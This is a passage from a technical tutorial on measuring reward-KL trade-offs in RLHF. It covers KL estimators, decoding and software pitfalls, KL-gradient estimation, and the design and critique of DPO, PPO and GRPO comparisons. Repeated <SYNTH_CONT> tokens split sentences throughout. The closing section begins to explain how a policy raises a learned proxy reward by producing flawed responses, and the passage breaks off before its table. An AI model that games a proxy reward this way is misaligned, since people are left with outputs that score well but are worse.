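The rare value has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 samples (0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905). If it doesn't appear, every sample has the log-ratio log(0.999/0.5) = 0.692, so k1 is almost right. k3 adds 0.5/0.999 − 1 = −0.499 to this, which gives 0.193.

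| Estimator | No rare value in 100 samples (90% chance) | One rare value (9% chance) | Average over all possible samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.692 | 0.623 | 0.685 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.430 | 0.259 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 5.119 | 0.685 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

k3 is unbiased only because an occasional huge overestimate balances many underestimates. A single rare value contributes 493 to the total. Since the samples in the typical case are all identical, their spread is zero and a standard error calculated from them gives no warning.

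This mistake can put a policy in an impossible position on the plot. If the common value has reward 1 and the rare one has reward 0, the policy's expected reward is 0.999. No policy can exceed a reward of 0.80 at a KL of 0.193 nats, so someone who used k3 would plot this one 0.20 above the optimal curve.

A simple check on k3 is to average exp(−ℓ) over the samples. The average should be close to 1, and k3 is unreliable when it is far from 1. Here it is 0.50, because the samples miss an outcome that accounts for half of the reference model's probability.

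### A test on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a version of GPT-2 already trained to write IMDb film reviews, which they trained further with DPO to write positive ones. To create the preference data, they sampled four responses for each of 5,000 examples and used a sentiment classifier to choose the more positive response in every pair.

They then took 512 reviews from the evaluation set, used the first 2 to 8 tokens of each as a prompt, and drew 4,000 responses per prompt from the trained policy. Dividing these responses into groups of 1, 5 or 10 per prompt gave many repeated estimates of the same KL. The table shows their average and standard deviation, in nats, after averaging over the prompts:

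| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator had about half the variance of k1, so it needed roughly half as many responses for the same accuracy. But k1's error was already only about 2% with one response per prompt. Multiplying k1's standard deviation by √512 gives about 3.6 nats for a single response, close to the Gaussian prediction of √(2 × 6.76) ≈ 3.7.

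k3 was 16 times as noisy as k1, and its average was 0.48 nats too low. Since k3 is k1 plus exp(−ℓ) − 1, exp(−ℓ) must have averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing the probability ratio. Missing rare responses, as in the two-value example, would have the same effect. They found that k3 was worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the reference model often writes negative reviews that the trained policy almost never produces.

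They also tried multiplying k3's correction by a coefficient chosen to minimise the variance, which they estimated from 1,000 samples. This removed the bias, but the result was no more precise than k1. The Gaussian case suggests that this is because the best coefficient shrinks as KL grows. In that case it equals 2 · KL/(exp(2 · KL) − 1), which is close to 1 at small KL but only about 0.00002 at 6.76 nats, so the best version of k3 at that KL is almost the same as k1.

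*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the Rao-Blackwellised estimator has more variance than k1. This contradicts a proof by Amini and colleagues that its variance is never higher. Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell co-wrote both papers.

The Rao-Blackwellised estimate can vary more than k1. Suppose the policy writes "a c" half the time and "b" half the time. The reference model starts with "a" 80% of the time, following it with "c" a quarter of the time, and writes "b" the other 20% of the time. Both of the policy's responses then have a reference probability of 0.2, so k1 always equals log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 and has no variance. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 1.609 for "a c" and 0.223 for "b". It also averages 0.916, but it varies because it replaces the first token's log-ratio with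 its mean, so the low log-ratio of "a" no longer offsets the high KL at the second token.

Re and colleagues suggest combining the two estimators as k1 + α · (Rao-Blackwellised − k1). With the best α, the combination is never noisier than k1. In their experiments on entropy, KL and related measures, the Rao-Blackwellised approach reduced the variance in every configuration, at best by as much as taking 17 times as many samples would. It is therefore a good default, but one should compare its measured standard error with k1's.

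### Length and truncation

Training logs often report KL per token, while the curves in the previous sections use KL over whole responses. If a model's outputs have visibly changed but the KL axis ends well below 1 nat, the axis usually shows a per-token average.

Papers average KL over tokens in different ways. The training objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) averages within each response first and then across responses. *KDRL* (2025) divides the total for a group of responses by their total number of tokens. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and an estimated KL of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and 18 nats. The first method gives 0.06 nats per token and the second gives 0.028. Multiplying by the mean length of 500 tokens gives 30 nats and 14 nats. The correct average per response is 14 nats, so one cannot convert a per-token figure to a whole-response figure without knowing how the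 software calculated it.

Per-token KL can fall while whole-response KL rises. If training raises a policy's KL from 6 nats over 300-token responses to 9 nats over 600-token responses, its per-token KL drops from 0.020 to 0.015 nats. A plot of KL against response length shows whether longer responses explain an increase in whole-response KL.

The sum should include the token that ends the response, since a policy can differ from the reference model in when it stops. It should exclude the prompt and any padding after the end.

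When responses have a maximum length, summing the terms up to that limit gives the KL between the two models' truncated responses, which is at most the KL between their full responses. This is the right quantity for the plot if the reward model also scores truncated responses and the optimal curve uses the same limit. Dropping the truncated responses is a mistake, because they often have the highest KL. If 10% of responses reach the limit and average 20 nats, while the others average 8, the correct average is 9.2 nats, but dropping the truncated responses gives 8. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) omits the KL loss for every response that reaches the maximum length, so training code like this needs checking before it is reused for measurement.

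### Decoding settings

All four estimators assume that the responses were sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the software reports. Developers often break this assumption by sampling at a low temperature, which makes probable tokens even more likely, or with top-p, which removes the least probable ones. If the software then scores the responses with the original probabilities, the average log-ratio estimates neither the KL of the original distribution nor the KL of the one that was sampled.

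Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The policy's KL is 0.023 nats. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is a different policy, with a KL of log(1/0.7) = 0.357 nats. Scoring the greedy samples with the original probabilities gives k1 = log(0.6/0.7) = −0.154, which is neither policy's KL. An average that stays negative as the sample grows is a clear sign of this error.

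k3 hides it. On the same samples, k3 equals 0.013, a plausible small number. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one implementation, k3 stays non-negative on tokens from another source but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

The remedy depends on which policy the plot should show. If it should show the policy as trained, one should sample at temperature 1 without truncation. If it should show the policy users interact with, the software has to score each token with the altered and renormalised probabilities, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for training. Even with these probabilities, k3 is unsuitable for a truncated policy, because the policy can no longer produce everything the reference model can. For the greedy policy above, k3 gives 0.057 instead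 of 0.357.

The reference model needs a fixed definition too. If top-p also truncates the reference model, it may remove a token that the policy uses, which would make the KL infinite. DeepSeek-V3.2 avoids a similar conflict between the old and current policies during training by saving the list of allowed tokens at each step and applying it to both. Whatever the choice, the reward and the KL must come from the same decoding settings. Otherwise the plotted point combines the reward of one policy with the KL of another.

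### Stale samples and the wrong direction

Responses saved during training usually come from a slightly older policy, π_old. Averaging the current policy's log-ratio over them gives

E_{y∼π_old} [ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ] = KL(π_old ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_old ‖ π)

Averaging log(π/π_ref) over samples that don't come from the trained model π can give an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref) that is too high or too low. If the samples come from the reference model, the expected average is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the negative of the KL in the wrong direction.

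Weighting each response by π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) corrects for stale samples, but the weights vary widely. In the Gaussian case, if the two versions of the policy are 1 nat apart, 1,000 weighted responses are only about as informative as 135 fresh ones. Per-token weights vary less, but, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they correct only the choice of the next token and not the distribution of the prefixes before it.

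A related problem makes the KL in PPO logs too low. Amini and colleagues found that open-source PPO libraries weight the old policy's responses to match the current policy π, but average the old policy's log-ratio, log(π_old/π_ref). The result is KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_old), which is too low by the distance the policy has moved since it generated the responses. Clipping limits that distance, so the estimate is adequate for training. For the plot, it is safer to draw new responses from the saved checkpoint.

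Using the wrong direction of KL can change the result greatly. In the example with policy probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.685 nats and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 2.76. Swapping the two models in the code, while still sampling from the policy, changes the average of k1 to −0.685 and the average of k3 to 0.31. The sign error is visible only in k1, so computing k1 alongside any other estimator is a simple safeguard.

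### Differences between software packages

Developers usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP. Even with identical parameters, the two assign different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in token probability is small, but the largest can reach 1.0, which means one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

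If the policy's probabilities come from the sampling program and the reference model's from the training program, small discrepancies between the programs add up. An average discrepancy of 0.002 nats per token adds 2 nats to the KL estimate for a 1,000-token response. The error grows with response length and can be mistaken for drift caused by training.

One can measure the error that software adds to the KL estimate by loading the reference model as the policy too. The true KL is then zero, so any clearly positive average comes from the software. Scoring both models with the same program reduces this error but does not eliminate it, because the responses still come from the sampling program's distribution.

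Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are especially vulnerable to mismatches between the sampling and training programs. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report describes cases in which the two programs used different parameters for identical input. The model's developers record which parameters are used during sampling and use the same ones in training, which they found crucial for stability. An evaluation of such a model can also reuse the recorded parameter choices when it scores responses.

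### Estimating the gradient of KL

Training with a KL penalty requires the gradient of KL, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce it. A good estimate of KL's value does not necessarily provide a good gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it, but differentiating an estimator on a fixed sample captures only the change in the log-ratio. For any unbiased estimator K, the full gradient is

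∇KL = E_π [ ∇K ] + E_π [ K · ∇log π ]

Adding K to the training loss and differentiating it gives the first term, and treating K as a penalty on the reward gives the second.

For k1, the first term averages to zero, so k1 works as a penalty in the reward, but using it as a loss only adds noise. Differentiating k2 gives ℓ · ∇log π, which is the second term for k1, so k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result. Differentiating k3 at a single token gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead.

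Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of the common value in the two-value example. The correct gradient is 0.0069, but differentiating k3 gives 0.499 on average, 72 times as much. The penalty is far too weak in the 90% of 100-sample batches without the rare value, where differentiating k3 gives only 0.0005, and far too strong in the rest.

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1:

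| Estimator and position | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No, averages zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

GRPO normally puts k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward instead improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions, and Llama's by 16% and 4%. These comparisons match β but not KL, so some of the gain may come from finishing at a different KL.

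*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* compares methods by their reward–KL curves. On mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves. The paper attributes this to the two directions of KL being nearly equal when the policy has moved only a little. Differentiating k1 was the least efficient method at every β.

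The choice mattered more at high KL. In the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL. The k3 loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL. A gradient for whole responses worked better still. Each token affects the KL of all the tokens after it, which a token-level loss ignores. The whole-response gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

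Using k3 as a loss on whole responses brings back the extreme values seen earlier. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 in whole-response training of diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly left to right. Only k2 gave stable and effective learning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) defines an estimator with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2, so the KL in a training log need not be the quantity whose gradient is used to update the model.

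Amini and colleagues tested whether a less noisy gradient improves the reward–KL trade-off. They derived a Rao-Blackwellised gradient that includes each token's effect on later ones, and compared it with the ordinary sampled gradient, which k1 gives when used as a reward penalty. Both gradients are correct on average. Using a variant of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, they trained the IMDb model to write positive reviews.

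Over five runs, reward and KL varied widely with the ordinary gradient, while the Rao-Blackwellised gradient consistently gave high reward at moderate KL. KL was measured with the Rao-Blackwellised estimator in both cases, and k1 showed the same trend, so the difference doesn't come from the measurement.

They then trained 18 models with each gradient, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1, and drew the joint frontier of all 36. The Rao-Blackwellised runs supplied 76% of the points on this frontier, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant in a permutation test, which compares the result with what random relabelling of the models would produce. Because the shares only count points, they do not measure how much more reward the better gradient gains at a given KL. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task. But it shows that the same algorithm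 with the same objective can produce different frontiers depending on how it estimates the KL gradient.

### What to report with a KL estimate

A reader can interpret and reproduce the horizontal axis if the report includes:

- **Quantity:** the direction of KL, the unit, and whether the figure is for whole responses or per token. For a per-token figure, give the averaging method and the mean response length.
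- **Reference model:** the exact checkpoint, with its temperature and any truncation.
- **Samples:** the checkpoint that generated the responses, the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt. Use fresh samples and the same prompts for every policy.
- **Estimator:** the Rao-Blackwellised estimate where the full distributions are available, with k1 as a check. Use the same estimator for every algorithm, and avoid k3 on whole responses.
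- **Noise:** the standard error of the estimate, and the average of exp(−ℓ) if k3 appears anywhere.
- **Decoding:** the temperature, top-p and other settings, and confirmation that the scored probabilities match them. The reward should come from the same responses.
- **Length:** the token limit, the share of responses that reached it and how the calculation treated them.
- **Software:** the programs that sampled and scored the responses, and the KL they give when the policy and the reference model are identical.
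- **Training penalty:** the estimator used in training, whether it was in the reward or the loss, and any correction for stale samples.

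## Run the comparison and judge the result

Once reward and KL can be measured for any policy, comparing two algorithms is a matter of experimental design. One algorithm's frontier can lie above another's because the algorithm is better, or because its developers tuned it more, ran it more often or measured KL from a different reference model.

### What to hold equal

All the algorithms should start from the same reference model, and the horizontal axis should show KL from that model even for an algorithm that trains with a different penalty. For example, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses two penalties in PPO, one for KL from the reference model, with weight α, and one for KL from the current policy π_t, with weight 1 − α. Together they are equivalent to a single penalty for KL from an interpolated model, proportional to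 π_ref^α · π_t^(1−α), which changes with the policy.

KL from the interpolated model can be far smaller than KL from the reference model. In the Gaussian case, a policy that is 10 nats from the reference model and very close to π_t is only 2.5 nats from the interpolated model at α = 0.5. Plotting KL from the interpolated model would therefore understate the policy's drift from the reference model by a factor of four.

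He and colleagues report that the two penalties improved PPO's reward–KL frontier on a helpfulness task, especially at high KL. They argue that the moving reference lets the policy reach high-reward responses that the reference model rarely gives. But a new penalty cannot raise the optimal curve. If training starts at the reference model and every update is exact, the policy after t updates is the reference model reweighted by

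exp( r(y) · (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ) / (αβ) )

This is an ordinary optimal policy at every t, and it approaches the optimal policy for coefficient αβ. Any real advantage over PPO must therefore come from better optimisation. Comparing the two methods at equal β would also be unfair, because at α = 0.5 the two-penalty version approaches the optimum for half that β.

Equal β can be misleading for standard algorithms too. GRPO usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a β of 0.07 acts like 0.007 on the original reward scale. The comparison should match the algorithms on KL, using whatever β each one needs to reach it.

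Some algorithms are also affected by changes in the reward that should make no difference. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that it can change PPO's updates. PPO scores a response by how far its reward exceeds the value function's prediction. Until the value function has learned the constant, the scores for all responses to that prompt are too high or too low. DPO and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Subtracting the reference model's average reward on each prompt before training removes this disadvantage for PPO without moving the optimal curve.

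Every policy needs the same evaluation prompts, reward model and decoding settings. It is best to use separate sets of prompts for training, for choosing settings and checkpoints, and for the final measurement. The report should state what information each algorithm received, because a list of preferred responses contains less information than the scores behind it.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. A new method tried with four values of an extra parameter has an advantage over a baseline tried with one value of β. A reasonable rule is to give each algorithm the same number of runs or the same computing budget, and to publish the range searched for every setting along with the runs that failed. If an algorithm's best result comes from a setting at the edge of its range, the search should continue in that direction.

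### Three ways to trace a frontier

In a sweep over β, a developer trains a separate policy at each value and plots each run's final reward and KL. The plot shows which trade-offs the developer can get by changing the penalty. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used such a sweep to compare DPO with DiscoPOP, a loss function proposed by GPT-4. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews at six values of β from 0.025 to 1. At the three lowest values, DiscoPOP had higher reward and lower KL than DPO.

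At β = 0.5 and 1, both methods had higher KL and lower reward than at small β. A larger penalty should reduce KL, so these runs had probably not reached their optimal policies, possibly because β also multiplies DPO's gradient and so changes the speed of training. The sweep also left out runs that did not converge. DiscoPOP got stuck writing negative reviews at β = 0.01 and collapsed at 2.5 and 5. A frontier of successful runs doesn't show these failures, which matter to a developer who doesn't know the safe range of β in advance.

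Checkpoints give many more reward–KL points for the same amount of training. They show the trade-offs available by stopping a run early, which may differ from those reached by training to convergence with a larger β. Checkpoints from one run also share its seed and settings, so 50 of them provide much less evidence than 50 runs.

Varying the sampling temperature takes the least compute, since it needs only one trained model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *LIRE* to compare PPO with the LIRE algorithm, which trains on several scored responses to each prompt. LIRE had a much higher win rate than PPO over the same range of KL. The reward model that judged the responses had also provided LIRE's training scores, so the test measured success at optimising that reward.

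Lowering the temperature favours responses that are already probable, whether or not they have high rewards, so it doesn't change a policy in the way that β does. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 75% of the time and two correct answers 15% and 10% of the time, and training moves the policy along the optimal curve to 60%, 24% and 16%. If each answer is a single token, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and renormalises them. The wrong answer rises to 81%, and the pass rate falls from 40% to 19%, which is below the reference model's 25%. A temperature sweep therefore shows how a trained model responds to changes in decoding, but comparing the training algorithms still requires a separate sweep over β.

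### Compare rewards at equal KL

Two algorithms rarely produce points at exactly the same KL, so comparing them requires interpolating between the points on each frontier. Straight lines are a safe choice. Suppose a developer randomly picks one of two trained policies to write each response. The mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of the two rewards, and its KL is at most the same weighted average of the two KLs, because KL is convex. By changing the odds, the developer can get the reward at any point on the line with no more KL than at that point.

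One can then choose several KL values in advance, within the range both algorithms cover, and read off each algorithm's reward at those values. Extending a frontier beyond its last point has no such justification.

Wu and colleagues compared DPO with P3O, their own algorithm, on summaries of Reddit posts. P3O draws two responses to each prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Their version of DPO, which was online and used the same reward model, needed 25% more KL than P3O to reach the same reward. A difference in KL at equal reward can also be converted into a difference in reward at equal KL.

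At equal KL, DPO gains 11% less reward than P3O if the gain is proportional to the square root of KL, and 20% less if it is proportional to KL itself. Wu and colleagues found that straight lines fitted their curves well, which favours the 20% figure, provided the lines pass close to the reference model's point.

Each of their points was an average over 200 prompts. At a KL of 10 nats, the log-ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats in the Gaussian case. With one response per prompt, the standard error of the KL estimate is 0.32 nats, or about 3%. Evaluation noise is therefore unlikely to explain a 25% difference, although the difference could depend on the particular training runs.

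P3O also had an extra chance to win because it has two versions, which differ in how they clip updates. On summaries, one version reached a slightly higher reward, but the plot includes only the other, which had a better trade-off. On dialogue, Wu and colleagues compared one version with PPO and the other with DPO. P3O's rewards were 0.1 to 0.3 higher, but the result would be more convincing if a single version had beaten both.

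### Uncertainty on both axes

An error in KL matters most where the frontier is steep. If the slope is 0.1, an error of 0.32 nats is equivalent to 0.03 of reward. If the slope is 1, it is equivalent to 0.32. Both errors can be combined by computing

z = r − s · ℓ

for each response, where r is its reward, ℓ its log-ratio and s the local slope of the frontier. The standard error of the average z is the uncertainty in the policy's height relative to the frontier.

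This is better than calculating the two errors separately and adding them, because reward and log-ratio come from the same responses and usually rise together. For an optimal policy with s = β, their variation across responses to the same prompt cancels completely. The log-ratio is r/β − log Z_β, so z equals β log Z_β for every response to that prompt, even though the individual rewards and log-ratios may vary widely.

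Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so one should average z within each prompt before calculating the standard error. Using the same prompts for both algorithms also reduces the standard error, because taking the difference on each prompt removes the variation that comes from the prompts themselves. If prompt averages have a standard deviation of 1 but the per-prompt differences between the algorithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.025 for the difference. Two separate sets of 400 prompts would give 0.071.

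### Separate a better algorithm from a luckier run

Extra prompts reduce the error in measuring a policy, but finding out what would happen if the developer trained it again requires several training runs with different seeds.

A frontier is especially sensitive to luck because it keeps only the best points. Suppose all the settings in a sweep are equally good, and reward at a given KL varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of 5 runs will be 0.058 above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 0.093 above it. An algorithm with 20 runs would therefore appear to beat an identical one with 5 runs by 0.035. Errors in KL add to the bias, since a checkpoint whose KL is underestimated also looks efficient.

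Measuring the chosen checkpoints again on fresh prompts removes the part of the bias due to evaluation noise. Removing the part due to training requires retraining with the chosen settings and new seeds, then plotting every new run.

The same bias arises when researchers choose between methods. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 loss functions on a dialogue benchmark, then tested the best ones on other tasks, including the film reviews. They singled out DiscoPOP partly because it did well on those tasks. Its slight lead over other losses on the film reviews therefore needs to be confirmed on a task that was not used to select it.

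With few runs, even a perfect separation between two algorithms is weak evidence. If two identical algorithms have three runs each, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of a particular one will beat all three of the other. The chance falls to 1 in 70 with four runs each and 1 in 252 with five. These figures come from counting the ways to assign the algorithm labels to the runs. Amini and colleagues used this kind of permutation test in their comparison of KL gradients. The test should shuffle whole runs, because shuffling checkpoints would treat one lucky run as many independent successes.

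One algorithm dominates another only if its reward is higher at every KL, not just on average. One way to test this is to resample the runs and prompts many times, redraw both frontiers each time and record the smallest reward gap between them. If that gap is positive in at least 95% of the resamples, it is fair to claim dominance over the KL range tested. Otherwise, the report can list the KL values at which one algorithm is clearly better.

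### The DPO experiment of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues helped make the reward–KL plot a standard test with an experiment on film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and gave it the beginning of a review to continue. The true reward was a sentiment classifier's score, so they could measure it exactly for any response. The classifier also labelled the response pairs used for DPO training.

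The sweep varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL from 3 to 12 nats for PPO. One version of PPO used a reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and two others, from different implementations, trained directly on the classifier's score. The sweep also included two simpler methods that do not optimise the KL-penalised objective. The 22 runs cover six methods or implementations, an average of fewer than four runs each. Each run was evaluated every 100 steps, so many points on the plot come from the same run and are not independent.

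DPO's frontier dominated even that of PPO trained on the true reward. This is surprising because PPO used the actual scores, while DPO's labels record only which response scored higher, not by how much. With perfect optimisation, PPO would have followed the optimal curve, which DPO cannot exceed. DPO's win therefore shows that these PPO runs were well below the optimum.

Rafailov and colleagues normalised PPO's rewards and tuned its settings beyond those of the standard implementation, so neglect of PPO doesn't obviously explain the result. However, PPO has many settings that can go wrong. Wu and colleagues list reward scaling and clipping, KL control, advantage normalisation and value function initialisation among the known sources of instability.

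Later comparisons did not always reproduce the 2023 ranking. Wu and colleagues found that online DPO learned faster than PPO and reached higher rewards, but used KL less efficiently. They suggest that DPO moves towards its target policy without using reward directly, so the intermediate policies may have a poor trade-off between reward and KL. This does not contradict the 2023 result, because Wu and colleagues used larger models, tested summarisation and dialogue, and trained DPO on fresh responses. Tang and colleagues found that online algorithms generally beat offline ones at equal KL. The 2023 result is best read as a ranking of particular implementations on one task.

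### PPO and GRPO against the optimal curve

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with the optimal curves they had estimated for safety on the BeaverTails dataset and for summarisation on TL;DR. They published the highest reward gain from each run in their sweeps, which had 13 runs per algorithm on BeaverTails and 15 on TL;DR.

The table summarises these figures. The "best of 5" column gives the average result of picking five runs at random and keeping the best, calculated with the same formula as best-of-n.

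| Task | Method | Average run | Best of 5 | Best run | Best run as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Optimal curve | – | – | 2.764 | 100% |
| BeaverTails | Best-of-n | – | – | 2.722 | 98% |
| BeaverTails | GRPO | 2.025 | 2.106 | 2.117 | 77% |
| BeaverTails | PPO | 1.621 | 1.958 | 2.084 | 75% |
| TL;DR | Optimal curve | – | – | 0.387 | 100% |
| TL;DR | Best-of-n | – | – | 0.385 | 99% |
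| TL;DR | GRPO | 0.247 | 0.276 | 0.282 | 73% |
| TL;DR | PPO | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.214 | 55% |

GRPO's lead over PPO on BeaverTails shrinks with more tuning, from 0.40 for a single run to 0.15 after five runs and 0.03 after thirteen. GRPO is the safer choice there for a developer who can do only a few runs, although the two methods' best results are almost equal.

Even the order of those best results is uncertain. Two GRPO runs on BeaverTails with identical listed settings reached 2.104 and 1.909, a difference nearly six times GRPO's lead over PPO.

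Luck is less likely to explain the distance from the optimal curve, because five GRPO runs on TL;DR with the same listed settings ranged from 0.249 to 0.277, while best-of-n reached 0.385. Choosing the best run also favours PPO and GRPO, so their shortfall is more convincing than it would be with only averages.

The percentages do not measure efficiency, however, because the maxima may occur at different KLs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues took each maximum over the whole range of the estimated optimal curve, which runs to 9.14 nats on BeaverTails, and some runs levelled off before the end of that range. If the optimal curve had a square-root shape, a perfectly efficient run would reach 77% of the maximum gain at only 59% of the KL, or 5.4 nats. A run that needed 9 nats to reach the same gain would have the same percentage but be less efficient. The plot of the selected runs is better evidence.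 It shows both algorithms well below the optimal curve at every KL tested.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that these runs were inefficient on these two tasks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret the result more broadly, as a structural limitation of current reinforcement-learning methods.

One reason for caution is that the search for good PPO settings was incomplete. The best PPO run on TL;DR, at 0.214, made six passes over each batch of responses, the most in the sweep. The next best, at 0.212, was the only run to use the lowest learning rate. Both settings are at the edge of the range tested, so further tuning might have found something better.

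Those two runs are also missing from the main plot, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered them too noisy. The plotted run reaches 0.187, so the exclusion lowers PPO's best result from 55% of the limit to 48%. The ranking doesn't change, since even the excluded result of 0.214 is far below GRPO and best-of-n. Leaving out unstable runs is reasonable if the aim is to show typical training, but a frontier should contain the best points an algorithm produced. Repeating the two runs with new seeds would show whether their rewards can be reproduced.

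The policies were also far from the optimal policies for their own training objective. PPO's best run on BeaverTails used β = 0.02. At that β, the objective at the end of the estimated optimal curve is 2.764 − 0.02 × 9.14 = 2.58 higher than the reference model's, while PPO's best checkpoint was at most 2.08 higher. By the gap identity, this shortfall of at least 0.50 puts the checkpoint at least 0.50 / 0.02 = 25 nats from its optimal policy. The plot therefore shows PPO's path during training but not where it would have ended.

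There is also some doubt about how KL was measured. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not state which estimator they used for PPO and GRPO. The best PPO run on each task used a temperature of 0.7. If the final evaluation or the optimal curve used a different temperature, the points and the curve would not be strictly comparable.

Earlier experiments suggest that at least part of such a gap can be closed. Ziegler and colleagues largely closed theirs by training PPO for longer, and Amini and colleagues obtained a better frontier by changing only the gradient estimate. Both groups used small models. If the gap reflected a structural limit, it would persist despite longer training, wider tuning and better gradient estimates. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test all of these.

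### Models trained to imitate best-of-n

Another test is to fine-tune the reference model on best-of-n responses, so that it learns to produce similar responses in a single draw. If the fine-tuned model matches both the reward and the KL of best-of-n, the network can represent a policy close to the optimal curve. The shortfall of PPO with the same network would then be a failure of optimisation.

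Gui and colleagues trained models to imitate best-of-n and obtained substantially higher win rates against the reference model, with little change in other properties of the text. This shows that a student, meaning a model trained this way, can learn much of what best-of-n does. But a student with a high win rate is on the best-of-n curve only if it also has the right KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not include a student in their comparison, so the near-optimal results in their plot are for best-of-n itself, which takes up to 10,000 draws per response.

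A student can fall short of the optimal curve because it cannot represent the differences between some responses. In the three-response problem, best-of-4 has a reward of 0.717 at a KL of 0.445 nats. If the student cannot distinguish the middle response from the best one, it can at best copy best-of-4's low probability for the worst response and keep the other two in their original ratio of six to one. Its reward is then 0.646 at a KL of 0.316 nats, where the optimal policy would earn 0.691. This puts the student 0.045 below the optimal curve, compared with 0.008 for best-of-4.

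The training loss can also be close to its minimum when the student's KL from the reference model is far off. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises KL from best-of-n to the student, which hardly penalises the student for occasionally producing text that best-of-n never would. If a student copies best-of-n perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise writes text with a log-ratio of 100 nats against the reference model, its loss is only 0.01 nats above the minimum, but its KL from the reference model is about 1 nat too high.

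For a fair test, a trained model's reward has to be compared with that of best-of-n at the trained model's own KL; matching the number of draws is not enough. Zhu and colleagues compared best-of-n with LIRE, which learns from a similar pool of scored responses. Under the reward model used in training, both methods' win rates rose as the pool grew from two to six responses per prompt. But best-of-6 cannot move more than log 6 ≈ 1.8 nats from the reference model, while a trained model has no such limit and can get a higher reward just by drifting further.

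Repeating the process can take a student far beyond the practical range of best-of-n. If a student copies best-of-4 exactly, the best of four draws from the student has the same distribution as best-of-16 from the reference model. Ten rounds would reproduce best-of-1,048,576, with a KL of up to 12.9 nats, without ever drawing more than four responses at a time. Errors carry over from each round to the next, so one should measure reward and KL after every round to check that the student is still following the curve.

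## Repeat the comparison with a gold reward

Most of the comparisons so far scored policies with the same reward that training optimised. A learned reward model overrates some responses, and a policy can raise its score by producing more of them. Scoring the same policies with a gold reward shows how much of the improvement is real. Each policy's KL stays the same, so its point on the plot moves only up or down.

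### How gold reward can fall while proxy reward rises

Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of response to a prompt. Ordinary responses have probability 0.79 and a gold reward of 0, good ones have probability 0.20 and a gold reward of 1, and flawed ones have probability 0.01 and a gold reward of −1. The proxy scores ordinary and good responses correctly but gives flawed ones a 2. The table shows the optimal policies for the proxy at four values of β:

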